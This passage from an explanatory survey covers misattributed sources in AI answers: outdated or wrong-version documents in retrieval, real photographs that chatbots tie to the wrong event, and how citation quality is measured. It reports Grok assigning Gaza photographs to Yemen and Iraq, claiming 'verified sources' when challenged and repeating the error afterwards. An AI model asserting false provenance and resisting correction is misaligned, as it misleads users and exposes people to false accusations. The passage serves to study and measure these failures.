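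Reasoning cut Qwen3.5's loss from 30.1 points to 11.1, but Nemotron-3-Nano lost 51.8 points with reasoning on, about as much as the worst model without it. Reasoning therefore doesn't guarantee a small loss, and it may not be why the two commercial models did so well. Reasoning can't be turned off completely in either of them, so the experiment can't separate its effect from their other strengths.

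The experiment also doesn't show how often such errors happen in use, because the researchers chose the collection dates. They have in mind a tool that fetches an old copy of a page today and finds a copy of the official page saved yesterday. Some web-scraping services return the time of collection, but it is unclear how often developers pass it on to the model.

Showing the real collection date, which was 178 to 755 days after the question date, had a smaller effect. The five open-weight models scored 3.5 to 15.2 points lower than when the prompt omitted collection dates, and the drop was statistically significant for three of them.

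A checker still needs the collection date, because a web page may have changed since the system read it. It makes sense to store the date in the system's records but leave it out of the prompt, at least for models like these five. Without the date, the models scored between 47% and 72% on the 128 pages, close to their results when the newer revision had the favourable date.

### Preferring the newest document

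The easiest remedy for outdated evidence is to rank newer documents higher. *NuggetIndex* (2026) describes a standard version, which multiplies a document's relevance score by a factor that shrinks with age:

new score = score × exp(−λ × age)

If λ is 0.1 per year, a ten-year-old document keeps about 37% of its score. A stricter method indexes only the latest version of each document.

Ahmed and colleagues tested a related formula that gives equal weight to similarity and recency, plus a small bonus for text that mentions replacing something older. For each question, the search covered one up-to-date document and two outdated ones. With accurate dates, the formula reduced poisoning by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points compared with ranking by similarity alone. For GPT-4o, the poisoning rate fell from 70% to 61% in law and from 62% to 53% in medicine. Three of the four reductions were statistically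 significant.

That is a modest gain, since outdated evidence still overturned more than half of the correct answers. The gain may be small partly because the formula scales years over the whole index. If the documents span 40 years, being four years newer adds only 0.5 × 4 ÷ 40 = 0.05 to a document's score, which a small difference in wording can outweigh.

The method also depends on having accurate dates. Without dates, the changes ranged from a 4.0-point improvement to a 1.1-point decline, and none was statistically significant. With wrong dates, the formula never selected the up-to-date document.

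This test could not reveal the main disadvantage of preferring new documents, because every question in it asked for the current answer. Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026), in *Asking For An Old Friend*, tested questions of German law, where the version in force when the events happened often decides the case. In one question, police stopped a driver on 3 March 2017, noticed a smell of alcohol and slurred speech, and ordered a blood sample without asking a judge, although one was available. Today's code of criminal procedure allows this, but the rule took effect only on 24 August 2017, so the order was unlawful. A system that retrieves the newest version will cite a genuine statute and wrongly conclude that the order was lawful.

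In another question, an auditor's negligence in March 2020 cost a company €1.2 million. The current commercial code caps liability in such cases at €1.5 million, which would cover the whole loss, but the cap in 2020 was €1 million, so the company can recover only that much.

On questions about older versions of the law, models with web search still scored 0.20 to 0.24 lower (on a scale from 0 to 1) when the facts dated from before October 2014 than when they were more recent. Prior and colleagues attribute this to search engines, which tend to return the current text. They found no significant difference when the models worked from memory or from a dated collection of statutes, so the evidence that models themselves are biased towards recent law is mixed.

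### Retrieving the version in force

Prior and colleagues propose filtering by date before searching. A program finds the date of the facts in the question and removes all versions of provisions that were not in force that day. The model then answers from what remains. In the blood sample case, the model would not receive the 2017 amendment.

On questions that depended on one older provision, Claude Opus 4.5 reached a fully correct conclusion 35% of the time from memory, 64% with web search and about 80% with the date filter. For ChatGPT-5.2, the figures were 50%, 47% and 73%. DeepSeek V3.2 gained less, reaching 50% at best.

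The filtered systems also had a well-organized collection of statutes, which the web does not offer, so the filter can't explain all of their advantage. But accuracy fell substantially when the researchers removed the filter for a subset of questions. A greater limitation is that each question included the date of the facts. A real client may not mention the date, in which case the system should ask for it.

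Software documentation needs the same approach, with version numbers in place of dates. *VersionRAG* (Huwiler, Stockinger and Fürst, 2025) gives the example of a question about a function in version 15.14.0 of Node.js, a system for running JavaScript. An ordinary search returned pages for versions 14, 15 and 16 that were nearly identical but differed in the status they gave the function.

Their system records which pages are versions of the same document, puts them in order and stores the changes between them. It then searches only the version that the question names. With the strongest of three models, it answered 90% of 100 questions correctly, compared with 58% for ordinary retrieval. On the 20 questions about a specific version, it answered 100% correctly, compared with 55% for ordinary retrieval. With the smallest model, overall accuracy rose only from 47% to 55%.

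Storing the changes between versions helps with claims that no single page supports. If a function appears in one version's documentation but not the next, the two pages together show when it disappeared, though neither records its removal. A system that cites only the later page for the removal misattributes the claim.

Each rule in a law or policy needs a start date and an end date. *TimelyRAG* (Nam, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses these dates to calculate a distance between a question and a rule. The distance is zero if the question's date falls within the rule's validity period, and otherwise it is the time to the nearer of the two dates. For the traffic stop on 3 March 2017, the distance is 0 for the old rule on blood samples and 174 days for the new one. The two texts are probably about equally similar to the question, so the distance should put the old rule first.

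This improved a standard measure of ranking quality by up to 28.6%. However, a language model wrote the 12,000 test questions, and the researchers generated the accompanying documents, including the dates the method needs. The full formula can also add a penalty for the time between a document entering the collection and the user asking the question. That favours recent documents, so it could work against questions about the past. A strict filter avoids this, but it will exclude the right rule if its recorded dates are wrong.

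Even accurate dates don't always identify the right rule. Nam and colleagues give the example of a university that changed its graduation requirements but let students who enrolled before 2021 keep the old ones. If such a student asks today, the system should cite the old rule, even though a newer one is in force. It therefore has to record who each clause covers as well as when it applies.

A simpler rule, which needs no validity periods, is to choose the latest revision saved on or before the question date. When Oh and colleagues asked models about the earlier of two dates, this rule raised accuracy by 15.0 to 30.9 points compared with showing them both revisions. It works well for questions such as which team a player belongs to. It is less suitable for events, because it excludes later accounts, which often correct earlier ones. For an election result, a page saved a month afterwards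 is usually a better source than one saved on election night.

Someone also has to supply the validity periods. An old rule seldom gives its own end date, which normally appears in the amendment that replaced it, so a system must update its record of the old document whenever a new one arrives. Official amendments make this feasible in law, but most web pages go out of date without notice. Even German federal law has no authoritative public database of past versions that a program can read, so Prior and colleagues relied on a privately run website.

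Finally, models can misuse the right documents even when they are given them. *Time Present and Time Past* (Sobhani, Sayeedi and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 644 customs documents from Bangladesh, in which an old duty rate remains the correct answer for the period it covered. With the relevant documents in the prompt, the best model averaged 68.5% across eight kinds of task. The best score for picking the right document, code or date from four options was 92%. But when the prompt opened with a confident statement of the wrong version, no model answered more than 28% of the questions correctly, even though the prompt also included the authoritative text.

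Those two scores are not directly comparable, because guessing among four options would be right 25% of the time, while a free-text answer with one wrong date could score zero. The low score still matters because users often paste an outdated rule into their question, and a date filter on the search would not remove that rule.

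## How real photographs get attached to the wrong event

A photograph rarely shows when and where it was taken, so most people learn this from a caption. Researchers call an unaltered photograph or video an out-of-context image when someone presents it as showing another event, place or time. An AI assistant can spread such an error by repeating a false caption, or create one by rejecting a true caption and supplying a false origin.

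### A girl in Gaza, placed in Yemen

On 2 August 2025, Omar al-Qattaa of the news agency AFP photographed Mariam Dawwas, a severely malnourished nine-year-old, in her mother's arms in Gaza City. Users of the social network X asked its chatbot, Grok, where the picture came from. Grok answered that it showed seven-year-old Amal Hussain in Yemen in October 2018.

In *Grok, is that Gaza?*, Orsini and Mahieddine (2025) reported for AFP that when users challenged the answer, Grok replied that it did not spread fake news and relied on "verified sources". It eventually admitted the mistake, but repeated the Yemen answer the next day. Meanwhile, people accused Aymeric Caron, a left-wing French lawmaker who had posted the picture, of spreading disinformation.

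Grok attached the real details of a famous photograph to a different one. Tyler Hicks took the famous photograph, of a child named Amal Hussain, for the *New York Times* at a hospital in Aslam, Yemen. She died days after it appeared, and Euronews (2018) described it as the human face of Yemen's crisis.

Grok had already made a similar error in July. Senator Bernie Sanders posted pictures of Yazan Abu Ful, a malnourished two-year-old whom Jehad Alshrafi of the Associated Press (AP) had photographed in Gaza's Shati refugee camp. *False claims about Gaza photos based on mistake by Elon Musk's chatbot* (Atkinson, 2025) found that Grok attributed them to a Yemeni hospital in 2016 and that the claim spread to Facebook. Grok also attributed one of al-Qattaa's July pictures to Yemen in 2016, and users accused the newspaper *Libération* of manipulation for publishing it.

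People do confuse the famines in Gaza and Yemen, which made Grok's answers easier to believe. Later in August, The JC reported that the Turkish broadcaster TRT World had illustrated a story about hunger in Gaza with a picture of a Yemeni child taken almost ten years earlier.

### A fire in Glasgow, placed in Tel Aviv

In March 2026, a fire destroyed a building near Glasgow Central Station. Someone posted a video of it on X with a caption about "firefighting efforts" in Tel Aviv, and Grok agreed that it showed Tel Aviv. Grok also insisted that a real photograph of the fire was AI-generated, according to Full Fact's *Grok wrongly claims footage of Glasgow fire shows blaze in Tel Aviv* (2026). (Full Fact is a British fact-checking organisation.)

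This time Grok accepted a false caption, whereas with Dawwas it contradicted people who had the origin right. Telling a model to trust captions more, or less, can't fix both errors.

Other assistants also got the Glasgow video wrong. From February 2026, Full Fact routinely asked Grok, ChatGPT and three Gemini models neutrally worded questions about the claims it was checking. ChatGPT wrongly traced the Glasgow footage to an October 2024 post by an Israeli outlet and named a street in Tel Aviv. Gemini 2.5 Pro also dated it to October 2024. In other cases, Gemini 3.1 Pro mistook a Corpus Christi procession in Poland for a protest in Southampton, and Grok and Gemini 2.5 Flash mistook Spanish football fans for protesters in Albania.

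Full Fact counted 39 major errors in five months, including errors about AI-generated images and plain text, but did not report how many questions it had asked. Google objected that the test used outdated models through a developer channel, and said the Gemini website consistently debunked the same claims. OpenAI objected that the prompts contained links to social media posts instead of the underlying files. A model that couldn't open the video may have been guessing from text, though even then it should not have named a street.

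### Searching for a description

A conventional reverse image search computes a fingerprint from a picture's colours, shapes and textures, then looks for copies of that picture. Chatbots have often described the picture in words and searched for those words instead. In 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism gave seven chatbots ten news photographs and asked for the place, date and source of each. Most of them searched this way, according to CJR's *Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos* (2025).

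Many pictures can fit the same description. One ChatGPT model labelled a photo of a house damaged by the 2023 earthquake in Morocco as a house in Ukraine, because photos of both houses showed a kitchen with a partly collapsed ceiling. Grok mistook the flooded streets of Valencia for Venice because a man in the photo wore a "Venice Beach" shirt. Only 14 of the 280 answers (5%) had the right place, date and photographer. GPT-5 did best, with just over a quarter of its answers fully correct, partly because it sometimes seemed to run a real reverse image search.

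The same mechanism probably explains the Dawwas error, although nobody has published a record of Grok's searches. A description such as "starving girl, hospital, war" would fit the picture of Amal Hussain, which many news sites had captioned and discussed for years, while the new picture was only a few days old.

Adam Berry, an AI researcher in Sydney, offered another explanation for Grok's errors about Gaza. Grok's published instructions told it to assume that media viewpoints were biased. That instruction may have contributed, but Le Chat, an assistant from the French company Mistral, also placed the Dawwas picture in Yemen, even though Mistral had trained it partly on AFP's articles.

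Correcting Grok in one conversation would not normally change the model that answers the next user, which helps explain why it repeated the error. In Full Fact's trial, several chatbots improved after the organisation published its articles, often citing them. Because the improvement came from relying on those articles, it would not extend to a picture that nobody has checked yet.

### Checking one photograph step by step

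Fact-checkers try to find out who made a picture, and when and where, much as historians do with a charter. AP's Abdel Kareem Hana took another widely disputed picture, of a girl pleading for food in Gaza City on 26 July 2025. Grok claimed that it showed a girl from the Yazidi minority fleeing Islamic State in Iraq in August 2014. Two checks, DW's *Fact check* (2025) and Dirga (2025), in *Grok gets it completely wrong with claims about Gaza girl photo*, together cover these steps:

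1. Look for copies. DW, the German broadcaster, ran a reverse image search, which led to AP.
2. Read the agency's record. It named Hana as the photographer and gave the place and date.
3. Look for other frames from the same scene. AP had 11 photographs of people struggling to get food at that community kitchen, and another of its pictures showed the same girl from a different angle.
4. Test the rival origin. Grok had credited Rodi Said of Reuters, so Dirga examined Said's 2014 photographs of Yazidi refugees. One showed a girl of similar age and features, but none matched.

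The fourth step also suggests where Grok's answer came from. Another Reuters photographer, Youssef Boudlal, had photographed a girl whom the caption described as a Yazidi fleeing Sinjar, and she looked vaguely like the girl in Gaza. Grok also dated the picture inconsistently, to 10 August in one reply and 11 August in another. On 28 July it cited AP's archive and identified the picture as Hana's, but the next day it again placed it in Iraq.

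A copy that predates an event can be enough to show that a photo or video doesn't depict it. In November 2026, people shared a video of red lights in the sky as footage of a suspected drone incident on 13 November at RAF Lakenheath, an air base in Suffolk. Full Fact rejected the claim in *Video of red lights in the sky predates suspected drone incident* (2026) because the video was older than the incident. Failing to find an earlier copy proves much less. GPT-5 called a real Reuters photograph of Gaza AI-generated partly because it had found no copy in the news.

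If no agency lists a picture, the checker has to work from what the picture shows. Full Fact matched the Glasgow photograph to a particular street and compared its details with other images of the fire. A checker can also compare shadows and wet ground with the weather on the claimed day. The original file may also contain EXIF data written by the camera, which can include the place and time, according to GIJN (the Global Investigative Journalism Network).

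AI can help identify where a photograph was taken from its landmarks. Bellingcat, an investigative group, tested 24 models on its own holiday photographs and rated Google's AI Mode the best at identifying locations, according to GIJN. But knowing which street appears in a flood photograph would not be enough to tell whether it shows this year's flood or the last one.

Agency records can also be wrong. Getty Images (2025), which distributes al-Qattaa's picture, gives Mariam Dawwas's weight as 10 kilograms, while AFP's article gives nine. That discrepancy is harmless, but DW describes a much more serious failure, in which AI-manipulated images from the Iranian agency SalamPix reached *Der Spiegel* and the broadcaster RTL through several reputable agencies. Those agencies had all got the images from the same French supplier, so their listings were not independent.

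### Judging a pair and recovering an origin

Researchers test programs on this problem in two ways. In the simpler task, a program receives an image and a caption and decides whether they belong together. In the harder task, it receives only the image and must identify the place, date or event.

High scores on the simpler task can be misleading. For *NepOOC-M*, Khatiwada (2026) collected 545 images from Nepal, each with one true and one false caption. On a measure that gives true and false pairs equal weight, the best program that used both image and text scored 94.56 out of 100, while a program that read only the captions scored 94.65.

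Much of the difference between the captions was in their style. A simple statistical model that used only features such as final punctuation, quotation marks and digits scored about 92.5. When Khatiwada removed the punctuation and retrained the larger programs, their scores fell by about 21 points. Most of the captions came word for word from fact-checking articles, whose writers may have worded and punctuated claims and corrections differently. A program that relied on this difference would miss a false caption that ended with an ordinary full stop.

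Older test sets have related problems. *Unveiling Modality Bias* (2025) notes that text-only methods can beat methods that use both text and images on the widely used COSMOS collection. For *Similarity over Factuality* (2024), Papadopoulos, Koutlis and colleagues built a program that only measured how similar the image and caption were to each other and to material from the web. It was competitive with far more complex systems even though it did not check whether anything was true.

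This flaw is worse in some test sets than in others. In *UNMATCH*, Li, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested their program on 838 image-claim pairs from the fact-checking site Snopes, some with manipulated images. It scored 69.8, compared with 57.9 for a program that read only the claims. When they paired true claims with the wrong images, the program's average estimated probability that a pair was false rose from 39% to 61%, so it was using the pairing. It still made far too many errors to be used without supervision.

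*NewsRECON* (Tonglet, Gurevych and colleagues, 2026) addresses the harder case of images that reverse search can't find. The researchers collected 88,859 news articles from 2010 to 2023, nearly all from the *New York Times* and the rest from the *Guardian*, and had a language model write captions for photographs that might illustrate each one. NewsRECON retrieves the articles whose generated captions best fit the image, re-ranks them by place and event, and uses their locations and publication dates to guess the image's location and date. The researchers removed every *New York Times* article that contained a test image so that the program could not look up the answer.

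They also gave the top three articles to models that read images and text. The table shows how the best of these models performed on *New York Times* photographs.

| | Exact date | Exact location | Combined score (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsRECON alone | 3.2% | 30.0% | 54.1 |
| Qwen2.5VL-7B alone | 3.2% | 32.5% | 54.9 |
| Qwen2.5VL-7B with NewsRECON's articles | 4.8% | 35.5% | 59.4 |

The combined score gives credit for near misses, which makes it a poor guide to misattribution. Its location part is:

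location score = max(0, 1 − distance in km ÷ 1,000)

Tel Aviv is about 70 km from Gaza City, so a program that placed Hana's photograph in Tel Aviv would score 0.93 for location, even though a newspaper that made the same mistake would have to print a correction.

The articles improved accuracy over the full test but also introduced errors. In a sample of 50 images, Qwen corrected five wrong locations when given the articles but replaced six right ones with wrong ones. NewsRECON was most useful on a second set of 624 images from fact-checking articles. Reverse search returned no web pages for 172 of them, and on those Qwen with the retrieved articles scored more than 8 points higher than an earlier system that depends on reverse search. The earlier system did better over the whole set.

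Even when NewsRECON finds an article about the right event, the article may not contain the photograph. A fact-checker can use the article as a lead, but a system that cited it as the photograph's source would create a new misattribution.

### Signed origin records

Some of this detective work is unnecessary if the photographer records a picture's origin when taking it. The C2PA standard, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, defines a record called a manifest that accompanies a file. A manifest can include the device, the time, the place, later edits and any use of AI. It also contains a digital signature and a hash, which is a short code computed from the file's data. Software can recompute the hash and check the signature to detect whether anyone has changed the picture or the manifest since the signing.

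The manifest is easy to lose. Many platforms compress uploaded pictures and strip attached data, and a screenshot is a new file with no manifest. A publisher can get around this by keeping the manifest in an online database and hiding a watermark in the picture that links to it. This works only if the watermark survives and the reader's software checks for it.

If Hana's camera had signed the disputed picture, an intact copy would have been strong evidence against a date in 2014. But the caption on a social media post is outside the file, so anyone could repost the picture with the name of another country and the signature would still be valid. If the caption is inside the manifest, the signature shows who vouched for it but doesn't prove that it is true. A camera will also sign the wrong time if its clock is wrong, and it can sign a new photo of an old picture displayed on a screen.

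An agency's signature has the same limit. If the French supplier had signed SalamPix's images on arrival, each newsroom could have confirmed where it got the images, but not that they were real.

An assistant that receives an intact file can still compare the signed time and place with the caption and report any conflict. It should conclude nothing from a missing manifest, because photographs from before the standard and most of the copies people ask about don't have one.

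## How misattribution is measured

Researchers need a way to score citations to compare systems or test whether a fix works. Most standard scores measure whether the cited source supports the claim. Some newer ones measure whether the model used the source, or whether it pointed to the right part of the page. Hardly any check whether the source belongs to the right date, event or origin.

### From "according to" to recall and precision

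In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) proposed a standard called "attributable to identified sources", which later tests build on. A sentence meets the standard if an ordinary reader would agree with the statement "According to the source, [sentence]". The reader may use simple reasoning, so a passage that gives George Harrison's date of birth and the month his first solo album came out supports the claim that he was 25 at the time.

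The formal definition also includes the time at which the reader interprets a statement, because a claim such as "George Harrison died over 15 years ago" is true only on some dates.

Paid raters applied the standard in two steps. They first read the system's sentence without the source and rejected the sentence if they couldn't tell what it meant. Then they saw the source and decided whether it supported everything in the sentence. The order mattered because raters who saw the source first tended to use it to fill gaps in the sentence.

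Two of the researchers also rated a small sample and were stricter than the raters. In the question-answering part of that sample, most disagreements about whether the passage supported the answer were over names. For example, one passage credited a charity fund to "mayer", and the answer credited it to John Mayer. The raters accepted the match, but the researchers did not, because the passage might have been about somebody else.

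Two years later, Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, automated the test in a benchmark called ALCE. It divides an answer into statements, usually sentences, and calculates two scores:

- **Citation recall** is the share of statements that their citations support. A statement scores 1 if it has at least one citation and the cited passages, read together, support all of it. Otherwise it scores 0.
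- **Citation precision** is the share of citations that are relevant to a supported statement. A citation scores 0 if its statement has a recall of 0. It also scores 0 if it does not support the statement alone and the other citations support the statement without it. Otherwise it scores 1.

Suppose an answer has three sentences. The first cites passage 1, which supports it, and passage 2, which is irrelevant. The second cites passage 3, which does not support it. The third cites passage 4, which supports it.

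recall = (1 + 0 + 1) ÷ 3 = 2/3

precision = (1 + 0 + 0 + 1) ÷ 4 = 2/4

Passage 2 scores 0 because passage 1 is enough without it, and passage 3 scores 0 because its sentence has no support.

The precision rule works well for claims that need two sources. In the earlier example of the recalled heater, neither the brochure nor the regulator's notice supports the claim alone, but removing either one leaves the claim unsupported, so both citations score 1. The rule is stricter about partial support. If passage 2 had confirmed half of the first sentence, it would still have scored 0, although the human raters in the study would have given it credit.

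A system can also score well without being useful. One that copies the top search result and cites it gets nearly perfect citation scores, so ALCE also scores fluency and correctness. Selecting answers by their automatic recall score inflates that score too. When Gao and colleagues generated four answers to each question and kept the one with the highest automatic recall, the score rose from 75.3 to 83.9 on one set of questions. Recall based on human ratings rose only from 74.7 to 79.3, about half as much.

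### Who decides whether a source supports a claim

Human judgment is the usual reference, but people make mistakes. In *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025) compared trained assessors with GPT-4o on entries to an annual competition for search systems. The assessors and GPT-4o both rated whether a cited passage gave full, partial or no support to a sentence, across 6,742 such pairs. They agreed on 56% of the pairs. GPT-4o was more lenient, marking 1,211 pairs as "no support" compared with the assessors' 2,338.

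Another person then judged 537 of the disagreements, including some from a second test in which the assessors had seen GPT-4o's labels. This person agreed with GPT-4o about half the time and with the original assessor about a third of the time. Assessors had overlooked statements in the middle or at the end of a passage, and may sometimes have relied on their own knowledge. One marked "no support" for a claim about the ages of Taylor Swift and Joe Jonas, although the passage stated it outright.

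Thakur and colleagues suggest that judge models can be a reliable alternative to people, but the judgments of one extra reader are weak evidence for that. GPT-4o also sometimes gave "partial support" to a passage that was on the right theme but supported nothing in the sentence. This matters for measuring misattribution because misattributed sources are often on the right theme.

The two kinds of judge agreed much more about whole systems than about single citations. Their rankings of the systems had a Kendall's tau above 0.79, where 1 means the rankings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated. A judge model may therefore be good enough to choose between two systems but not to decide which citations in an answer are bad.

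ALCE uses an entailment model, a smaller network trained to classify whether one text follows from another. The model takes little compute to run, but it outputs only yes or no, so it can't detect partial support. It matched human verdicts 85.1% of the time on recall and 77.6% on precision.

A judge model is a general language model given written instructions, and it can use a finer scale. Organisers of large evaluations now use judge models to fill gaps in human assessment. *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* (2026) reports that GPT-5 Mini supplied 7,961 citation verdicts that assessors had not made. Its precision and recall were both about 0.81 on a balanced sample of 1,000 pairs that people had judged.

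### Reporting agreement

The share of verdicts on which two judges agree can be misleading when most citations are good. Researchers therefore often report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two judges check 100 citations and each flags 10 as bad, but only 5 are flagged by both. They agree on those 5 and on the 85 that neither flagged, which is 90% of the citations. If each had flagged 10 at random, they would still have agreed on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% on average. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.44. The raw agreement is high even though each judge misses half of the citations the other flags.

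Real evaluations have the same problem. *Resources for Automated Evaluation of Assistive RAG Systems* (2026) compared a judge model with people on a related task, grading reports that help readers assess the news. The model and the people agreed on 86.7% of verdicts, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.50. AC1, a different correction for chance, was 0.85 for the same verdicts.

How often a judge model agrees with humans also depends on which human judgments it is compared with. A review of medical uses, *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), describes one that agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority only 51% of the time.

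Some studies of citations report much better agreement. *Verified Misguidance* (2026) compared a judge model with the majority of three annotators and found a kappa of 0.79 to 0.88. *LegalCiteTrust* (2026), a test of Chinese legal research reports, found a kappa of 0.82. These figures come from different tasks and labels, so they don't show which judge is best. The choice of judge can also change the result considerably within one study, as it did in Jeong's audit of biomedical answers.

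### When a metric moves to new data

Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein (2026), in *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?*, tested whether an automatic metric that works on one dataset works on others. They ran eight metrics on 1,610 claims from four datasets in which people had labelled whether the cited evidence supported each claim. The table shows three of the eight and a judge model. BERTScore compares the meanings of individual words in two texts, and MiniCheck is a model trained to check claims against documents.

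The scores are AUROC values. AUROC is the chance that a metric rates a random supported claim above a random unsupported one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Dataset | Entailment model | BERTScore | MiniCheck | Claude Opus 4.8 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttributedQA (short claims) | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| LFQA (long answers) | 0.53 | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Stanford-GenSearch | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
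| ExpertQA | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.73 |

The entailment model was the best of the eight automatic metrics on AttributedQA and almost useless on LFQA. The reason may be the length of the evidence, which averaged 103 words in AttributedQA and 321 in LFQA. The same model was also the best on HAGRID, a dataset with long answers but short quoted evidence. But doubling the amount of text it could process did not help on LFQA, and Ding and colleagues don't claim to have found the cause. A second entailment model, with different training, scored 0.72 on LFQA, so not all entailment models fail on that dataset.

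A metric's performance on some datasets was a poor guide to its performance on another. Ding and colleagues chose the metric with the best average on three datasets and applied it to the fourth. On average, its AUROC was 0.17 lower than that of the best metric for that dataset. When they used MiniCheck every time, the gap was only 0.04.

The judge model always performed better than chance, but it cost about 100 times as much and returned no usable score for 15% of the sample. Its figures in the table exclude those cases.

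Ding and colleagues also had Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 label 160 claims separately. The models agreed closely with each other (κ = 0.83) but only moderately with people (about 0.47). Some of the human labels are probably wrong, as in the study by Thakur and colleagues. But the two models may also make the same mistakes, so their agreement doesn't show that they are right. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) makes a similar objection to taking a majority vote among several judge models, because there is still no trusted answer to check the vote against. Anyone who adopts a metric should therefore first test it on a sample of the citations it will be used on, carefully labeled by people.

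### Measuring whether the model used the source

A source can support an answer even if the model didn't use it. Rashkin and colleagues trained two models to answer questions without seeing the documents that contained the answers. Raters still found that the documents supported 22% to 25% of the answers they could understand.

*ProvenAI* tests for use by removing each retrieved document in turn and generating the answer again. It measures the change in the answer, Δa, as 1 minus the share of distinct words that the old and new answers have in common, and the change in the citations, Δc, in the same way. It then combines them:

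influence = 0.8 × Δa + 0.2 × Δc

Suppose the answers before and after removing a document share 6 of their 10 distinct words, so Δa is 0.4. The citations change from documents 1 and 2 to documents 1 and 3, so they share one of three documents and Δc is 0.67. The removed document's influence is 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.67 = 0.45.

Each document then gets one of four labels:

| | Influence at or above the threshold | Influence below the threshold |
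|---|---|---|
| The answer cites the document | Used | Hallucinated citation |
| The answer does not cite it | Uncited but influential | Low influence |

("Hallucinated citation" is a confusing name here, because the document is real.)

In the paper's worked example, the question is whether the film directors Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. The model answered correctly and cited the two right documents. But one of those documents fell below the threshold, while seven documents that the model did not cite were above it.

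This is weaker evidence that citations conceal what shaped the answer than it looks. The threshold for counting a document as influential is normally the median influence for that question, so about half of the documents will count as influential however large or small the effects are. The mean influence in this example was 0.97 out of 1. If that is the mean for the ten documents, each scored at least about 0.65, so even the "hallucinated" citation had a large measured effect.

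The formula also counts changes in wording, so an answer that restates the same fact in different words can register as a large change. If a document makes the model more confident without changing the answer's wording, the formula does not detect the change. The researchers would have preferred to compare the probabilities the model gave to each word, but their software did not provide those probabilities.

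Removing documents also takes a lot of computation. With ten documents, each question takes 11 runs, and the researchers switched this step off for their main test of 7,405 questions. The finding about influence therefore rests on the one example. A larger study would also need reruns with no documents removed, for the same reason the planting probe needed a control.

### Locating the passage or page region

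Someone checking a citation to a 40-page report may have to search all of it. ALCE avoids this by having systems cite 100-word passages. For documents with tables and charts, some newer tests require a model to draw a box around its evidence on the page.

Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CiteVQA*, tested 20 models this way, using 1,897 questions about 711 PDF files. They covered each piece of evidence on a page in turn, asked a strong model the question again, and marked the piece as crucial if the model could no longer answer.

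The score for a model's box is the area it shares with the correct box, divided by the total area the two boxes cover. A score of at least 0.5 counts as a match. For example, a box of the right size that is a third of its width too far to the left just passes.

The main score, strict attributed accuracy, is the share of questions with both a good answer and good citations. The answer must get at least 4 out of 5 from a judge model. The citations must either match at least 60% of the crucial regions or get at least 4 out of 5 for relevance from the judge.

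| Model | Average mark for answers (out of 100) | Strict attributed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 86.1 | 76.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.1 | 59.0% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 85.9 | 17.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 72.3 | 22.5% |

The first three models gave about equally good answers but differed greatly in their citations. The first column is an average mark and the second is a share of questions, so the gap between them is not an error rate.

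A low score could also mean that a model is bad at drawing boxes. Ma and colleagues found that slightly misplaced boxes caused only 1% to 5% of the failures, while boxes on the wrong page or the wrong part of the page caused 35% to 52%. Most of the other failures were wrong answers. Poor box drawing may still explain some of the larger misses, since a model that is very bad at coordinates may miss the right paragraph altogether. In one of their examples, Qwen3-VL-235B answered correctly, but its boxes were blank or cut off the evidence.

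A test can separate the two skills by having the model quote its evidence and using software to find the quotation on the page. *Evidence Attribution in Visual Document Understanding without Coordinates or Region Labels* (2026) does this. Combined with extra training, the approach raised an 8-billion-parameter model's strict attributed accuracy from 22.4% to 33.8%.

### Passing the test with the wrong source

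Even a perfect support score does not rule out misattribution. Suppose a resident of Eastmere hears that something is wrong with the town's tap water and asks an AI system what to do. The system finds a page on the local newspaper's website that reads, "Residents of Eastmere should boil tap water until Friday." It answers, "The Eastmere Herald advises residents to boil tap water until Friday," and cites the page.

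The page is from 2023, when a water main burst. This week's problem is a chemical spill, and boiling does not remove most chemicals. The newspaper had also copied the advice from the water company's notice. The answer therefore gets the date, event and origin wrong, but it repeats the page almost word for word. An entailment model would very likely pass it, and so would a person who saw only the sentence and the text of the page.

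Under the original standard, a rater could have caught the wrong date, but only by knowing when the newspaper published the page. "Until Friday" means this Friday when read this week, and the page doesn't support that date. ALCE's formula doesn't include a time, and Thakur and colleagues' instructions to GPT-4o included only the statement and the passage. Giving the judge the question, today's date, and the page's date and publisher would help, though judge models may handle dates as badly as the models they check.

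### A proposed test with matched pairs

A more direct test would change only the detail that determines whether a source belongs, then check whether the system's citation changes. Parts of this test already exist. Ahmed and colleagues kept a document the same and changed the question's date, and *LegalCiteTrust* scores the existence, fidelity and applicability of each citation separately. *DocAttriBench* (2026) lets a model return an empty box when it can't find the answer.

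Ding and colleagues mixed the passages behind a sentence with five passages from other questions, chosen to share as many words with the sentence as possible. A metric based on shared words ranked a wrong passage first 22.5% of the time, compared with 6.6% for one based on embeddings. An older version of the same page would probably be harder to reject than a passage about something else.

The following design combines these ideas. It is a new and untested proposal:

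1. Choose a question that a real document answers. This unedited version is the control, and the system should answer it and cite the document.
2. Make one change so that the document no longer fits. Either keep the document and change the date, entity or event in the question, or keep the claim and substitute a near-identical document.
3. Run the two versions separately, with one document each time.
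4. Have the system enter its answer and the source for that answer in separate fields. It may leave the source blank, and in the edited version it gets full credit for doing so.
5. Count the pair as correct only if the system gives the right answer and cites the document in the control, and does not cite it in the edited version.

| Kind of error | Control | Edited version |
|---|---|---|
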